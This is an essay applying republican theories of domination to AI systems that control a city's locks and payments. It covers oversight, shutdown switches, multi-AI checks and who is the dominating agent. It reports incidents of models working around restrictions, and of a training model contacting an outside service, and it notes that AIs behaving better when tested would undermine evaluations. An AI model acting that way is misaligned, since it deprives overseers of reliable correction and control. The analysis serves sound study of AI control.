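Pettit thinks that restraint in the powerful party's motives is almost never enough. In his view, neither kindness nor a sincere belief that interfering would be wrong ends domination. In a passage that Simpson quotes, he points out that someone with that belief may still come to prefer interfering, out of weakness of will, malice or "a will for evil". External checks can contain domination by removing the option of interfering, by replacing it with a worse one, or by putting it "cognitively off the menu". In the city, cutting the cable between the AI and the locks would remove the option. An alarm that shut the AI down whenever it misused a lock would replace the option with a worse one. If the shutdown was certain enough, the AI might stop considering the option.

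Simpson calls this view the Externally Controlled Will Requirement. It holds that anyone able to interfere with others dominates them unless something outside that person's will controls the ability. He notes that Pettit can't give it up, because if kindness were enough to prevent domination, a kind slaveholder's slaves would be free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-republicans deny that self-restraint by the powerful can even reduce domination.

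Pettit makes one exception, for an internal check that disables the power-holder as a phobia does. Unlike a conscience, a phobia works like an external check because it holds whatever the person decides. Imagine a jailer with a horror of touching keys. He may decide to lock a prisoner in, reach for the key and freeze, so the phobia stops him just as a broken key would. A jailer with principles never reaches for the key, but nothing would stop him if he gave up his principles.

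Even so, the jailer could tell a colleague to turn the key, or have a therapist treat the phobia. The phobia protects the prisoner only if the jailer can neither get around it nor get rid of it. A similar restraint in an AI's motives would protect people only if the AI could not act through other people or programs, retrain itself, or build a successor without the restraint.

### Three AIs that never lock anyone out

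Suppose three cities have AIs with perfect records. The conscientious AI knows that it could lock any resident out, but chooses not to because it thinks doing so would be wrong. The innocent AI has the same access to the locks, but its designers trained it so that locking someone out never occurs to it. The disconnected AI may often think about locking people out, but it has no link to the locks and no way of getting anyone else to work them.

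On Pettit's view, the conscientious AI dominates its city because, like the kindly master, it could interfere if it chose to. The disconnected AI lacks that power, so it doesn't dominate the city even if it hates every resident.

Pettit requires a dominator to know about its power, but not to think about using it. The innocent AI therefore wouldn't dominate anyone if it had no idea that it could lock people out. But an AI that secures a city's doors every night must know what locks do. It is like a host carving a roast, who knows what the knife could do but never thinks of stabbing a guest. Because it knows about its power, it would still dominate people, even if it never thought of locking them out.

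A defender of the innocent AI could answer that locking a resident out is not among the options it considers. Whether that helps depends on why the AI doesn't consider it. If the AI would freeze when somebody suggested locking her out, it has something like a phobia. If it would consider the suggestion on its merits, a single message from the resident's enemy could introduce the option, and from then on only the AI's conscience would protect her.

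An agent's ignorance of its own power protects other people only until the agent learns of that power. Niko Kolodny has objected that groups whose members don't realise what they could do together are likely to find out. Pettit agrees, but says this shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it has begun. That is a fair answer about groups of neighbours, who may never find out, but it is much less reassuring about an AI, because the abilities that make an AI useful would also help it discover what it could do.

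Kolodny's own ideal, that nobody should rank below another person, is easier for the conscientious AI to meet. Lovett and Pettit report that he thinks a resolute disposition to refrain from using a power is enough to prevent inferiority. But as Pettit explains, Kolodny also thinks weaker people can make themselves inferior by submitting, for example by showing gratitude that a power over them has not been used. Residents who felt thankful whenever a door opened would be doing something similar. However, Kolodny restricts relations of inferiority to human beings, so his theory doesn't strictly apply to the city's AI.

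### Desires an AI could not have

Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master, but he considers a stronger internal check. People might stay free if the AI could not act against their interests because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doesn't think it is enough to guarantee that the AI never will want to, because it would still be able to harm people if it did.

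He has several doubts about this solution. Something with hardwired limits on its desires may not be an agent, in which case it would not be genuinely intelligent. He also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if its designers had misunderstood what was good for people, hardwiring its motives would make the mistake permanent.

Luck replies to the doubt about agency with two examples. He hopes that his readers can't form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, perhaps because of their biology or psychology, and he says they would still be agents. He admits that this is only one desire and that Sparrow may have a much larger set in mind, so his second example is God, who on the definition he uses can't have any immoral or irrational desires. People don't usually conclude from this that God is not an agent.

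Luck seems to be right that something can be an agent even if there are desires it can't have, and readers who don't believe in God can reach the same conclusion from Pettit's definition. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of those circumstances. This definition doesn't require the system to be capable of every desire.

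It is less clear that an AI that can't want to interfere with people would leave them free. Republican theorists test for power by supposing that an agent wants to interfere and asking whether it would succeed. An AI that controlled every lock would succeed, but the test supposes a desire that this AI can't have. If the test can fairly suppose that desire anyway, the AI dominates people, and so does every strong adult who could never bring themselves to hurt a child. If it can't, a slaveholder who is incapable of cruelty seems to dominate nobody.

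One reply is to distinguish the person who holds a power from the position that confers it. A slaveholder may be incapable of cruelty, but the law still lets him sell the people he enslaves or leave them to a crueller heir, so his character does not limit the authority they are subject to. Similarly, hardwired desires might make an AI that controls a city's locks harmless, but they would not limit what the next version could do with those locks if the operator replaced it.

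### "Good laws" and "a wicked people"

Pettit distrusts character as a protection for freedom, but the Black abolitionists Melvin Rogers writes about in *Being a Slave of the Community* had reason to distrust laws not backed by good character. Hosea Easton warned in 1837 that neither sound laws nor a sound constitution could do much for "a wicked people". Rogers explains that laws depend on people who are willing to apply them faithfully.

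Frederick Douglass told a convention in 1848 that Black people in the northern states were not slaves to individuals but were in many respects "the slaves of the community". Rogers describes what this could mean for a free person. Harvard's medical school admitted Martin Delany and two other Black men in 1850. A majority of the students passed resolutions against their admission, saying they would not keep such company even in the street. The faculty decided to let the men finish the current course but admit no more Black students. Delany left in March 1851 and was not allowed back.

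Rogers concludes that legal protection against arbitrary power is necessary but not sufficient. If people think some of their neighbours are naturally inferior, they will apply equal laws unequally, and the vote alone won't change that. He acknowledges that Pettit also wants norms of proper regard, but argues that it is very hard to see someone as deserving regard after learning to see them as a natural slave. The abolitionists disagreed about what to do. David Walker and Easton thought white Americans could change, but Delany had given up on this by 1852 and argued for emigration.

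The political theorist Ian Shapiro makes a different case for character, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only Black children. The Black children have much more to fear, even though he has the same capacity to hurt all of them. A theory based only on capacities misses this difference. It also misses the difference between an impartial city AI and an equally powerful one that is biased against people who criticise the trams.

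Rogers wants good character as well as external checks, so his argument doesn't support a company that offers a well-trained AI in place of a court. It also applies to the people who run the court, because a right of appeal won't help the residents of a poor district if the judges think those residents deserve to be locked out. And it applies to decisions too small for a court. An AI that obeyed every rule but held some residents in low regard could give them the least convenient clinic appointments for years.

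Simpson goes further than Rogers and rejects the Externally Controlled Will Requirement. He thinks people don't threaten anyone's freedom if their internal controls are good enough, and that an internal control is normally good enough if it makes them respond to the right reasons. He places himself in a tradition that Quentin Skinner traces to Machiavelli and Montesquieu, who thought the spirit of rulers and people mattered more than the institutions of government, whereas Hume held the opposite view.

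The conscientious AI might meet Simpson's condition. But Simpson accepts relying on virtue because people who live together can't avoid it. They can avoid giving one system control of every door. Relying on virtue is also safer when many people have it independently. If one villager turns violent, the others can restrain him, but nobody could restrain an AI that controlled the whole city.

### The tutor and the emperor

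Philosophers have tried before to make a ruler safe by shaping his character. Seneca tutored the young Nero and, soon after Nero became emperor, wrote him an essay called *On Mercy*, but Nero later ordered Seneca to kill himself.

Unlike Seneca, an AI developer can test an AI thousands of times before giving it any power, and can retrain or withdraw it afterwards. Training changes the AI's motives, so any restraint it produces is an internal check. But the developer's ability to retrain the AI later is an external check, provided that the AI can't resist.

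The developer holds that check, not the residents. If the developer answers to nobody, this won't satisfy republicans who want the residents to hold the control themselves, or those who would accept suitable laws or allies. If it retrains the AI whenever residents are treated badly, it does so only because it wants to, so the residents depend on the developer's good will instead of the AI's. They are like people enslaved by a man who has trained his overseer to be gentle. Their position would improve if they could sue for the retraining, or if a regulator they had some influence over could order it.

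Better training methods could make the residents more dependent. A method that reliably makes an AI gentle could probably also make it harsh, or loyal to one person. Whoever controls the training, or steals a copy of the model and trains it further, can decide how the AI treats everyone. If training worked badly, the developer would have less control over the residents, but the residents would have more to fear from the AI itself.

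### What the developers ask of their models

Two of the leading developers publish documents describing the character they want their models to have. *Anthropic's constitution for Claude* (2026) relies mostly on good values and judgement, but also includes a short list of things Claude must never do. Claude is supposed to treat these prohibitions as limits on which actions are open to it, not as considerations to weigh against others. This is close to Pettit's idea of taking an option off the menu, except that here training is supposed to remove the option.

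The constitution also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, generally above its wider ethical judgement. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and might give a model bad values without the model noticing. That is a good argument for external checks, but Claude's willingness to accept those checks also comes from training, so bad training could damage both its values and its respect for oversight. Oversight is a reliable safeguard against bad training only if it also works on a model that doesn't accept it.

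In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and adds harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models are to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement where instructions run out. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. A model that understood the reasons for its restraint would be closer to Simpson's virtuous citizen than to the jailer with a phobia. It might behave better in unforeseen situations, but it might also reason its way to an exception to that restraint.

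### What a good record can prove

Documents like these describe what developers want, and residents would still have to judge how well the training had worked. An AI could fail residents without wanting any power over them. It might run into a restriction during an ordinary task and work around it instead of stopping. If an AI locked someone out of a clinic as a side effect, that person would be no more able to get in than if the AI had meant to exclude them.

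These incidents show that current models come up with ways around restrictions, so these models are not innocent in the sense described above. The incidents don't show that any model wanted power over people, since a model can work around an obstacle only to finish a task. But someone locked out of a clinic as a side effect of an AI's task would be just as unable to get in as someone the AI meant to exclude.

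Even a low failure rate adds up over many tasks. If an AI had a 1% chance of breaking its limits on each task, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred tasks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A defender of non-interference should care a great deal about how often an AI breaks its limits, because an AI that does so less often is less likely to interfere with people. For Pettit, even a failure rate of zero would not settle whether the AI dominates anyone, because domination depends on what the AI is able to do and the rate only shows what it tends to do. But a single failure is enough to show that a restraint does not disable an AI the way a phobia would.

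Proving that a restraint is reliable takes much more evidence. Ben, the city resident from the earlier example, had a 0.01% chance each year of a block on his payments. To be 95% confident that the true risk was no higher than that, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Each trial would have to tempt the AI as much as a year of running the city. And if the AI could recognise a test and behaved better when it did, even 30,000 clean trials would be very weak evidence about Ben's risk.

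## What human control over a powerful AI would require

No realistic number of trials without interference could show that an AI in charge of a city's locks will always leave people alone, so the residents would need a way to control it. Republican political theorists have long faced a similar problem with the state. A state strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them, and it constantly interferes with them through taxes, policing and punishment. Pettit thinks people can still be free under such a state if they control how it interferes.

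### How a people controls a state

Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* quotes Pettit's definition of control, under which people control a result if they have some influence over the process that leads to it and use that influence to steer it in a direction they want. A crowd that shouted random demands at a minister might change government policy every week without controlling it.

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit adds that every citizen must have an equal share in this influence, and that the influence must not depend on the government's willingness to listen, because a government that listens only out of courtesy can stop. He thinks the safeguard is a public disposed to resist a government that ignores it.

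In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes three things a dominating state could do: stop people from leaving, single some of them out, or impose any laws it liked on everyone. The table lists his remedies and possible equivalents for the imagined city.

| Power | Pettit's remedy for the state | A counterpart for the city's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people in | A constitutional right to leave | Station exits that anyone can open by hand |
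| Singling people out | General, stable laws that officials apply uniformly | Public rules for every lock and payment, and a court that can reopen doors |
| Imposing any rules it likes | Elections, scrutiny of appointments, and challenges in the courts, the media and the streets | Residents choose who sets the AI's rules, and can get a rule suspended while they challenge it |

Pettit doubts that the rule of law can hold unless several centres of power, including at least independent courts, check one another. An AI that wrote the rules for the city's locks, applied them and heard the complaints would not meet this requirement, however good its rules were. It might still satisfy Frank Lovett's early account, on which effective public rules are enough.

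A right to object is worth little if the power-holder can note the objection and carry on. Tony Rost gives an example from the European Union in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. If enough national parliaments object that a draft law deals with something the EU should leave to its members, the European Commission has to review the draft but may then keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the draft lacked support in the Council, where member governments sit, not because it accepted the objections.

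Even under good institutions, people lose arguments. Pettit gives the example of someone who learns that the state will build a prison in their backyard. On his "tough-luck test", popular control is adequate if people like this have good reason to think they were merely unlucky. The test can be met even if some officials were hostile, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility.

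It is hard to check whether personal dislike affected a council's decision, because the council can't repeat the vote with its members' dislikes removed. Checking an AI's decision might be easier. Suppose a city's AI refused a clinic bed to a woman who had complained about the trams. A court with its own copy of the system could run the decision again without her name or complaints. If the answer stayed the same, she would have some reason to think the refusal was bad luck rather than a response to who she was or what she had said.

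Making the public able to resist is harder. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down just by withdrawing their support. Pettit calls this a fallacy. People pay a despot's taxes because each expects the others to pay, and they have no shared plan for stopping. The city's residents are in the same position, since anyone who stops using the AI's payment system on their own can't buy food. To resist, they would need a shared plan for doing without the AI, with cash in the shops, tram barriers that work by hand, and a signal that everyone recognises. Even that plan would not stop an AI that didn't need anyone's cooperation.

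### Six tests of a superior authority

Rost asks whether this kind of control could survive if the power-holder were far more intelligent than everyone it governed. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public job, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. A constitution confines it to that job and leaves everything else to existing governments. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence tries to do its job, so any failures he finds don't come from bad motives.

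He then applies six tests, drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

| Test | Question | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it answer for that, and impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
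| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and direct it? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure; better institutions might help |

The result for legitimacy depends on distinguishing reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem, but Rost expects that people also couldn't follow a superintelligence's reasoning, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways they can't.

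Subsidiarity fails because the AI's job would tend to grow. Voters who saw it do well might give it more tasks one at a time, each for a sensible reason. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would be inclined to approve afterwards if that worked. The edges of any job are also vague. For example, a city can't plan its clinics' opening hours without considering its trams. Rost thinks an independent body that enforced the limits of the mandate could help.

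In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for another's weakness. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and politicians can appoint new ones. Rost argues that all of these checks on a superintelligence would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so they would weaken together.

The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform an institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. According to Rost, this remedy "loses its target" if the power comes from the gap in ability itself.

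One objection is that Rost's result is circular. He takes his tests from theories that value public reasoning and contestation, then applies them to something that, by definition, nobody can keep up with. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. That shows the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that the result for a superintelligence was ever in doubt.

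Rost's conclusion about domination also requires showing that superior intelligence gives an AI power over people. A chess program can beat every member of a club without having any power over them. A superintelligence with no connection to the city's locks couldn't shut any doors, and if residents could cancel its decisions at will, its intelligence alone wouldn't mean that it dominated them. Rost's best reply is that people who can't understand its decisions won't know which ones to cancel.

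### Knowing when to overrule it

Suppose the residents can cancel any of the AI's decisions, and 10 in every 1,000 are harmful. A panel of reviewers objects to 9 of the 10 harmful decisions, but also to 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 9 of its 108 objections, or about 8%, are correct. If cancelling a sound decision does the city 1 unit of harm, acting on the panel's objections does 99 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if each of the 9 harmful decisions it stops would have done more than 11.

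Now suppose the decisions become so complicated that the panel can only guess, and it objects to half of them. It cancels 5 harmful decisions and 495 sound ones, which is worthwhile only if each harmful decision would do more than 99 units of damage. But if harmful decisions are that damaging, the residents would do better to cancel everything. The panel's judgement no longer adds anything, so sensible residents would either shut the AI down or stop overruling it.

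People would still have a formal right to overrule the AI, and using it would change what happened. But they couldn't use it to steer the AI in a direction they wanted, and Pettit's definition of control requires that ability as well as influence.

### Controlling what one doesn't understand

Rost infers that control depends on "cognitive comparability", a rough match in understanding between those who govern and those they govern. This seems too strong as a general rule. Pettit describes the people in a democracy as a team with ready plans for a limited range of situations, like lifesavers on a beach. Lifesavers have to recognise when a current is carrying a swimmer out to sea and know how to respond, but they don't have to understand ocean currents.

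People can control an AI they don't understand, but only if they accept that they will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Suppose an AI controls the doors of a city's clinics. A resident doesn't need to follow the AI's reasoning to notice that a door won't open, and the city could station guards with orders to force any door that stays shut for five minutes, whatever the AI's reason for shutting it. But the guards might then force a door that the AI had shut because of a gas leak.

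Having plans ready doesn't help with harm that nobody recognises. If the AI set wages in a way that made one district slowly poorer over twenty years, the residents might never have an obvious reason to act. They also couldn't easily work out how the district would have done without the AI. Rost's assumption looks right in this case, at least if the residents have no expert help they can trust. He suggests confining such an AI to matters where people can judge the results. By that standard it could run the trams, since passengers can see whether they arrive on time, but not the city's economic policy.

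### A halt within 35 seconds

Human control over a powerful AI requires that the AI actually stop when people decide to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles its most advanced models from training to release. The company relies on isolation and monitoring for research models, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that can stop them. Model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if Control Room itself fails.

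That default is valuable from a republican point of view, because the models run only while a working system permits them to. For a similar reason, Romans could give a dictator full authority in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days. Rost points out that this arrangement depended on a community that could enforce its expectations on the dictator. A default that switches a model off, by contrast, is meant to work without the model's cooperation.

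The 35 seconds for a shutdown start only when someone has decided to act. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes an incident on 20 September in which a model in training contacted an outside service. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster shutdown mechanism can shorten only the part of such a delay that comes after the decision to stop.

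OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A developer can manage for eleven days without its research models, but a city that relied on an AI to pay wages and open clinics would need to have kept other ways of doing both. People will hesitate to halt an AI if doing so would leave them without food or medicine, so the city would have to be able to run without the AI and would be wise to practise doing so.

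Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research systems. Once a model is on general release, the company relies more on the model's own alignment, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigating problems afterwards.

### AIs that check one another

Residents who can't judge an AI's decisions might have other AIs judge those decisions for them. Rost thinks any workable plan for a governing superintelligence would probably need several systems that check one another. This arrangement would resemble the divided constitution that Pettit recommends for the state.

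Suppose the city's AI can't lock anyone out unless two other AIs, built by different developers, agree. If each wrongly agrees 1 time in 100, independently of the other, then 1 in 10,000 wrongful attempts succeeds. But if a shared flaw makes both agree 1 time in 200, the success rate is about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high. The protection therefore depends much more on how different the two AIs are than on how reliable each one is.

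Whether dividing power among several AIs protects people also depends on what each AI can do alone. If three AIs could each lock every door in a city, and each was strong enough to deter the others from attacking it, any one of them could still lock the residents in or out. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that even people with equal power can dominate each other. If two neighbours both own guns, either could shoot first, and neither controls what the other does. MacRae rejects this, since neither neighbour is the other's master. That reply doesn't apply to the city's residents, because they are not the AIs' equals.

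The city might instead give every resident a personal AI of the same strength. The residents would then be like the armed neighbours. Any of them could freeze another's payments, and perhaps only fear of retaliation would stop them. Whether or not that counts as domination, they would have good reason to fear one another, so they would fail Pettit's eyeball test.

A better arrangement would require all the AIs to agree before any of them could shut a door, but let any one of them reopen it. The residents would also need a human institution that could overrule all the AIs at once, because without one they would be under the control of a group of AIs instead of a single AI.

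### A ceiling on the gap

If the trouble comes from the gap in ability between people and AI, developers could try to keep that gap small. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to this gap, with safeguards required before each increase in AI's ability.

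A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, the same as if the model had been choosing evenly among four words each time.

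But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks and can make a model much better at those tasks without improving its text prediction. Models could therefore become much more capable while staying within a limit on perplexity.

Even a perfect measure of an AI's ability would not measure its power. The city's AI dominates the residents because it controls every lock and nobody can overrule it, and an AI with human-level intelligence in the same position would dominate them too. A ceiling on ability could still keep the AI's decisions simple enough for people to judge. In the review panel example, the panel might then catch nine harmful decisions out of ten instead of guessing.

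### Who holds the checks

Developers currently hold most of these checks themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches the framework's highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to adopt such a policy.

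Publishing the framework lets outsiders see what OpenAI has promised and complain if it breaks those promises, which gives the public some influence. The 35-second halt gives OpenAI control over its models, but it gives the public no control over the models or OpenAI, because nobody outside the company can order it. A ceiling that labs agreed among themselves would have the same weakness, since those labs could also raise it. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which could let others make part of that decision.

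Governments could also hold a switch to shut down an AI. In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. In a city that depended on its AI, a government with such a switch could threaten everyone's wages, so republican theorists would want courts and published rules to govern the switch's use.

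Elections alone might not give residents enough control over that government. Dzoba argues that Pettit overlooks how much more influence elected legislators have than their voters. He would make it easier for poorer people to win office, and would give ordinary citizens their own ways to check officials and change laws. In the city, for example, a petition with enough signatures could suspend one of the AI's powers for a week while a court considered the complaint. Residents of a poor district might not be able to pay an engineer to find out which power to complain about, so the city would have to provide one to give them an equal share of influence.

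## Whether an AI can dominate, or only the people behind it

Residents need to know who holds power over them before they can decide whom a court or a petition should restrain. So far, this report has treated the city's AI as a master. But neo-republicans hold that only agents can dominate. If the AI isn't an agent, either someone else dominates the residents or nobody does.

### From a points table to an AI with a budget

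Pettit's definition of an agent requires only that a system reliably pursue a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. The system needn't always succeed, and the definition doesn't mention consciousness. Pettit calls agents plan-making if they can work out what to do in a fairly open range of situations, as a local council can, and plan-taking if they have ready plans for only a few, as lifesavers on a beach do.

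Pettit used to say that only those who make plans have a will. In his 2026 paper, he sets that restriction aside and says that lifesavers with unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim would dominate swimmers. The change matters for software because much of it follows ready-made plans.

Suppose the city's clinics use a fixed scoring rule. Patients get 3 points for being over 70 and 2 for a chronic illness, they lose 1 for a missed appointment, and the clinics admit anyone with at least 3. The rule turns facts about a patient into a number, and it would produce the same scores even if every clinic stood empty. It has no goal, so it isn't an agent of either kind.

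If we add a program that raises the threshold when waiting rooms are full and lowers it when they are empty, the combination pursues a goal in a few situations. It therefore technically meets the definition of a plan-taking agent, and a thermostat probably does too. The definition seems too easy to meet, but this is only a small problem for Pettit's theory, because a dominator must also know about its power to interfere, and this program has no representation of the people it turns away.

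A chatbot can handle requests that nobody foresaw and change its approach when the user complains, so it looks like a plan-maker, at least for the length of a conversation. Its power is more limited, since it can't lock a clinic. But it can falsely tell a resident that the clinic doesn't treat people from her district, and misrepresenting an option counts as interference. The chatbot has little power over her if she can phone the clinic, but a lot if everything she learns about the city comes through it.

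The clearest case of an AI that could itself dominate people is an autonomous agent, which is software that pursues a goal over many steps with tools of its own. Suppose an agent has to keep the clinics within budget and has access to their bookings, rotas and locks. It tries shorter hours, finds that costs haven't fallen enough, and closes two clinics on Tuesdays. No person wrote that plan, and to estimate the savings, the agent had to represent the patients it would turn away. If those patients can't direct or check the agent, it can count as dominating them under Pettit's definition, which makes no exception for machines.

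One objection to the idea that an AI can dominate is that a program only does what its code and inputs make it do, so it has no will for anyone to depend on. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) resists this by treating AI systems as agents that make choices. It defends less demanding criteria for free will than most earlier work on the subject, but doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them. A republican may not need to show that an AI has free will to argue that it can dominate. Philosophers still dispute whether humans have free will, and a slave would still be unfree if his master had none.

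### Whose change of mind would shut the door

Even if some AI systems can dominate people, they aren't necessarily the ones doing it. Some writers blame the AI itself, others blame the people who build and own it, and others blame a social structure in which no single agent is the master.

*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) mostly attributes domination to the people behind AI. Maas argues that in sectors such as healthcare and public administration, developers and deployers hold uncontrolled power over everyone their systems affect. They make the decisions, the opacity of the systems makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, and the surrounding economy and law strengthen their position. On this view, saying that technology dominates is only shorthand. But Maas wavers, allowing in a footnote that an algorithmic system can count as an agent because it changes state depending on who interacts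 with it. The same is true of a lock with a card reader. The abstract of *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), also by Maas, places the domination between "the AI and the person subjected to the AI".

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes that, roughly, one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. A system that applies pre-programmed rules may be only a tool, with the power held by the people who installed it. But a system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that its makers can't effectively control. Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude are already fairly clear cases, but he insists that this doesn't imply they are conscious or morally responsible.

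This test is useful, but it suggests that either the AI or its owner must be the master, when people can have two. An overseer on a plantation may know that the owner will dismiss him if he whips anyone, but he can still whip someone tonight. Similarly, if the company behind the city's AI needs a day to reverse a lockout, a resident who urgently needs a doctor depends on the AI's willingness to let her in. She also depends on the company, which could order the AI to keep her out, so calling the AI a dominator doesn't excuse the company. The company would be the sole master only if the AI could do nothing without its approval.

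The idea that a structure can be to blame for domination predates software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nineteenth-century "labor republicans" who complained that workers without land or tools had to accept a boss, even before any particular boss had power over them. Similarly, a resident might be free to refuse any one company's AI but still have to accept some company's, because every landlord and employer requires one, even though no company arranged this alone. Maas reaches a similar conclusion, that digital domination is a symptom of an economic order that lets companies innovate with little public control.

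Neo-republicans usually reply, as Pettit did to Gädeke, that only agents dominate and structures help them do it. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan, who calls this "the facilitation view", objects that it makes a tyrant essentially the same as a bandit in an alley, since each has uncontrolled power by one means or another. Lazar also sets structures aside, because he thinks other concepts describe their effects well enough. The neo-republican view is more useful for deciding whom to restrain, because a court can't summon an economic order. But it deals poorly with the resident who hasn't yet chosen an AI, because her lack of alternatives already limits her and no particular agent has power over her yet. Neo-republicans can call her situation unjust and support a right to pay in cash, but they can't call it domination, though that matters less if the remedy is the same.

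### Inferior to whom?

Niko Kolodny's rival ideal, which Pettit calls non-subordination, makes the identity of the power-holder matter even more. On Kolodny's view, a person can be subordinate by being under someone's power, by having less power than others do over third parties, or by getting less regard than others for no good reason. The people involved must also register the difference, for instance when the stronger one uses it or the weaker one submits. Subordination is less objectionable if it is brief, confined to a few matters or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way. Kolodny says such factors "temper" it.

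Kolodny holds that a person can be inferior only to another human being, which rules out inferiority to an AI. He holds this partly because he thinks it would be a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. He traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. He accepts that a state has a will and that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable, but he finds inferiority to another person more clearly objectionable.

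The restriction matters less in an ordinary deployment, because people control the system. If executives can use the city's AI to decide who gets paid, residents can complain that those executives stand above them. The two ideals have different implications when no human controls the AI. Taken strictly, non-subordination implies that there is no inferiority even in the future Marvin Minsky imagined, where computers keep people as pets. This is hard to accept, because people there might fear their keepers and thank them for their restraint, just as subordinates do. Kolodny could still object to the alien power, but his objection would then rest entirely on a complaint he considers secondary.

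### Replacing the official with a machine

If the problem lies in relations between people, a government could try to remove it by automating officials' work. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that neo-republicans and egalitarians have strong reasons to welcome this. They define rule by automation as replacing officials' discretion with an automated process when the state administers, enforces or adjudicates the law. A simple example is a camera that issues tickets to drivers who run red lights.

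Sparks and Jayaram start from a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Suppose citizens have equal influence over that standard, accept the reasons for it, and can challenge any search. Pettit thinks discretion is unobjectionable under conditions like these, provided that people also have good grounds to trust the officer. Sparks and Jayaram disagree. They argue that the standard is vague, so courts will often defer to the officer, and the person stopped still depends on the officer's will. An automated system, they argue, has no will, treats like cases alike, and doesn't have to be pleased.

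One objection is that officials can impose their will through the system they choose. Sparks and Jayaram answer that legislators can do the same through laws. They also argue, in line with Frank Lovett's early view, that even a self-serving rule is an improvement if the people who made it can't adjust it for each person. To satisfy stricter republicans, they add that the people's representatives should install the system, that citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and that it should weigh only factors everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm that met none of these conditions would carry out the bankers' will.

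Sparks and Jayaram also find support in Kolodny, who has written favourably of inherited laws because the dead can't be anyone's social superiors and the living are equal in having had no influence over those laws. They say the same holds for machines, which have the advantage of also being able to enforce the law.

Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone would feel deeply uneasy imagining a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were just. Perhaps this is because people want a judge who could one day be put on trial too, though few judges ever are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it is enough that judge and defendant could have had each other's roles. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this. If a society chose its lifetime rulers by lottery in childhood, everyone could say "it might have been me", but the rulers' decisions would hardly be democratic.

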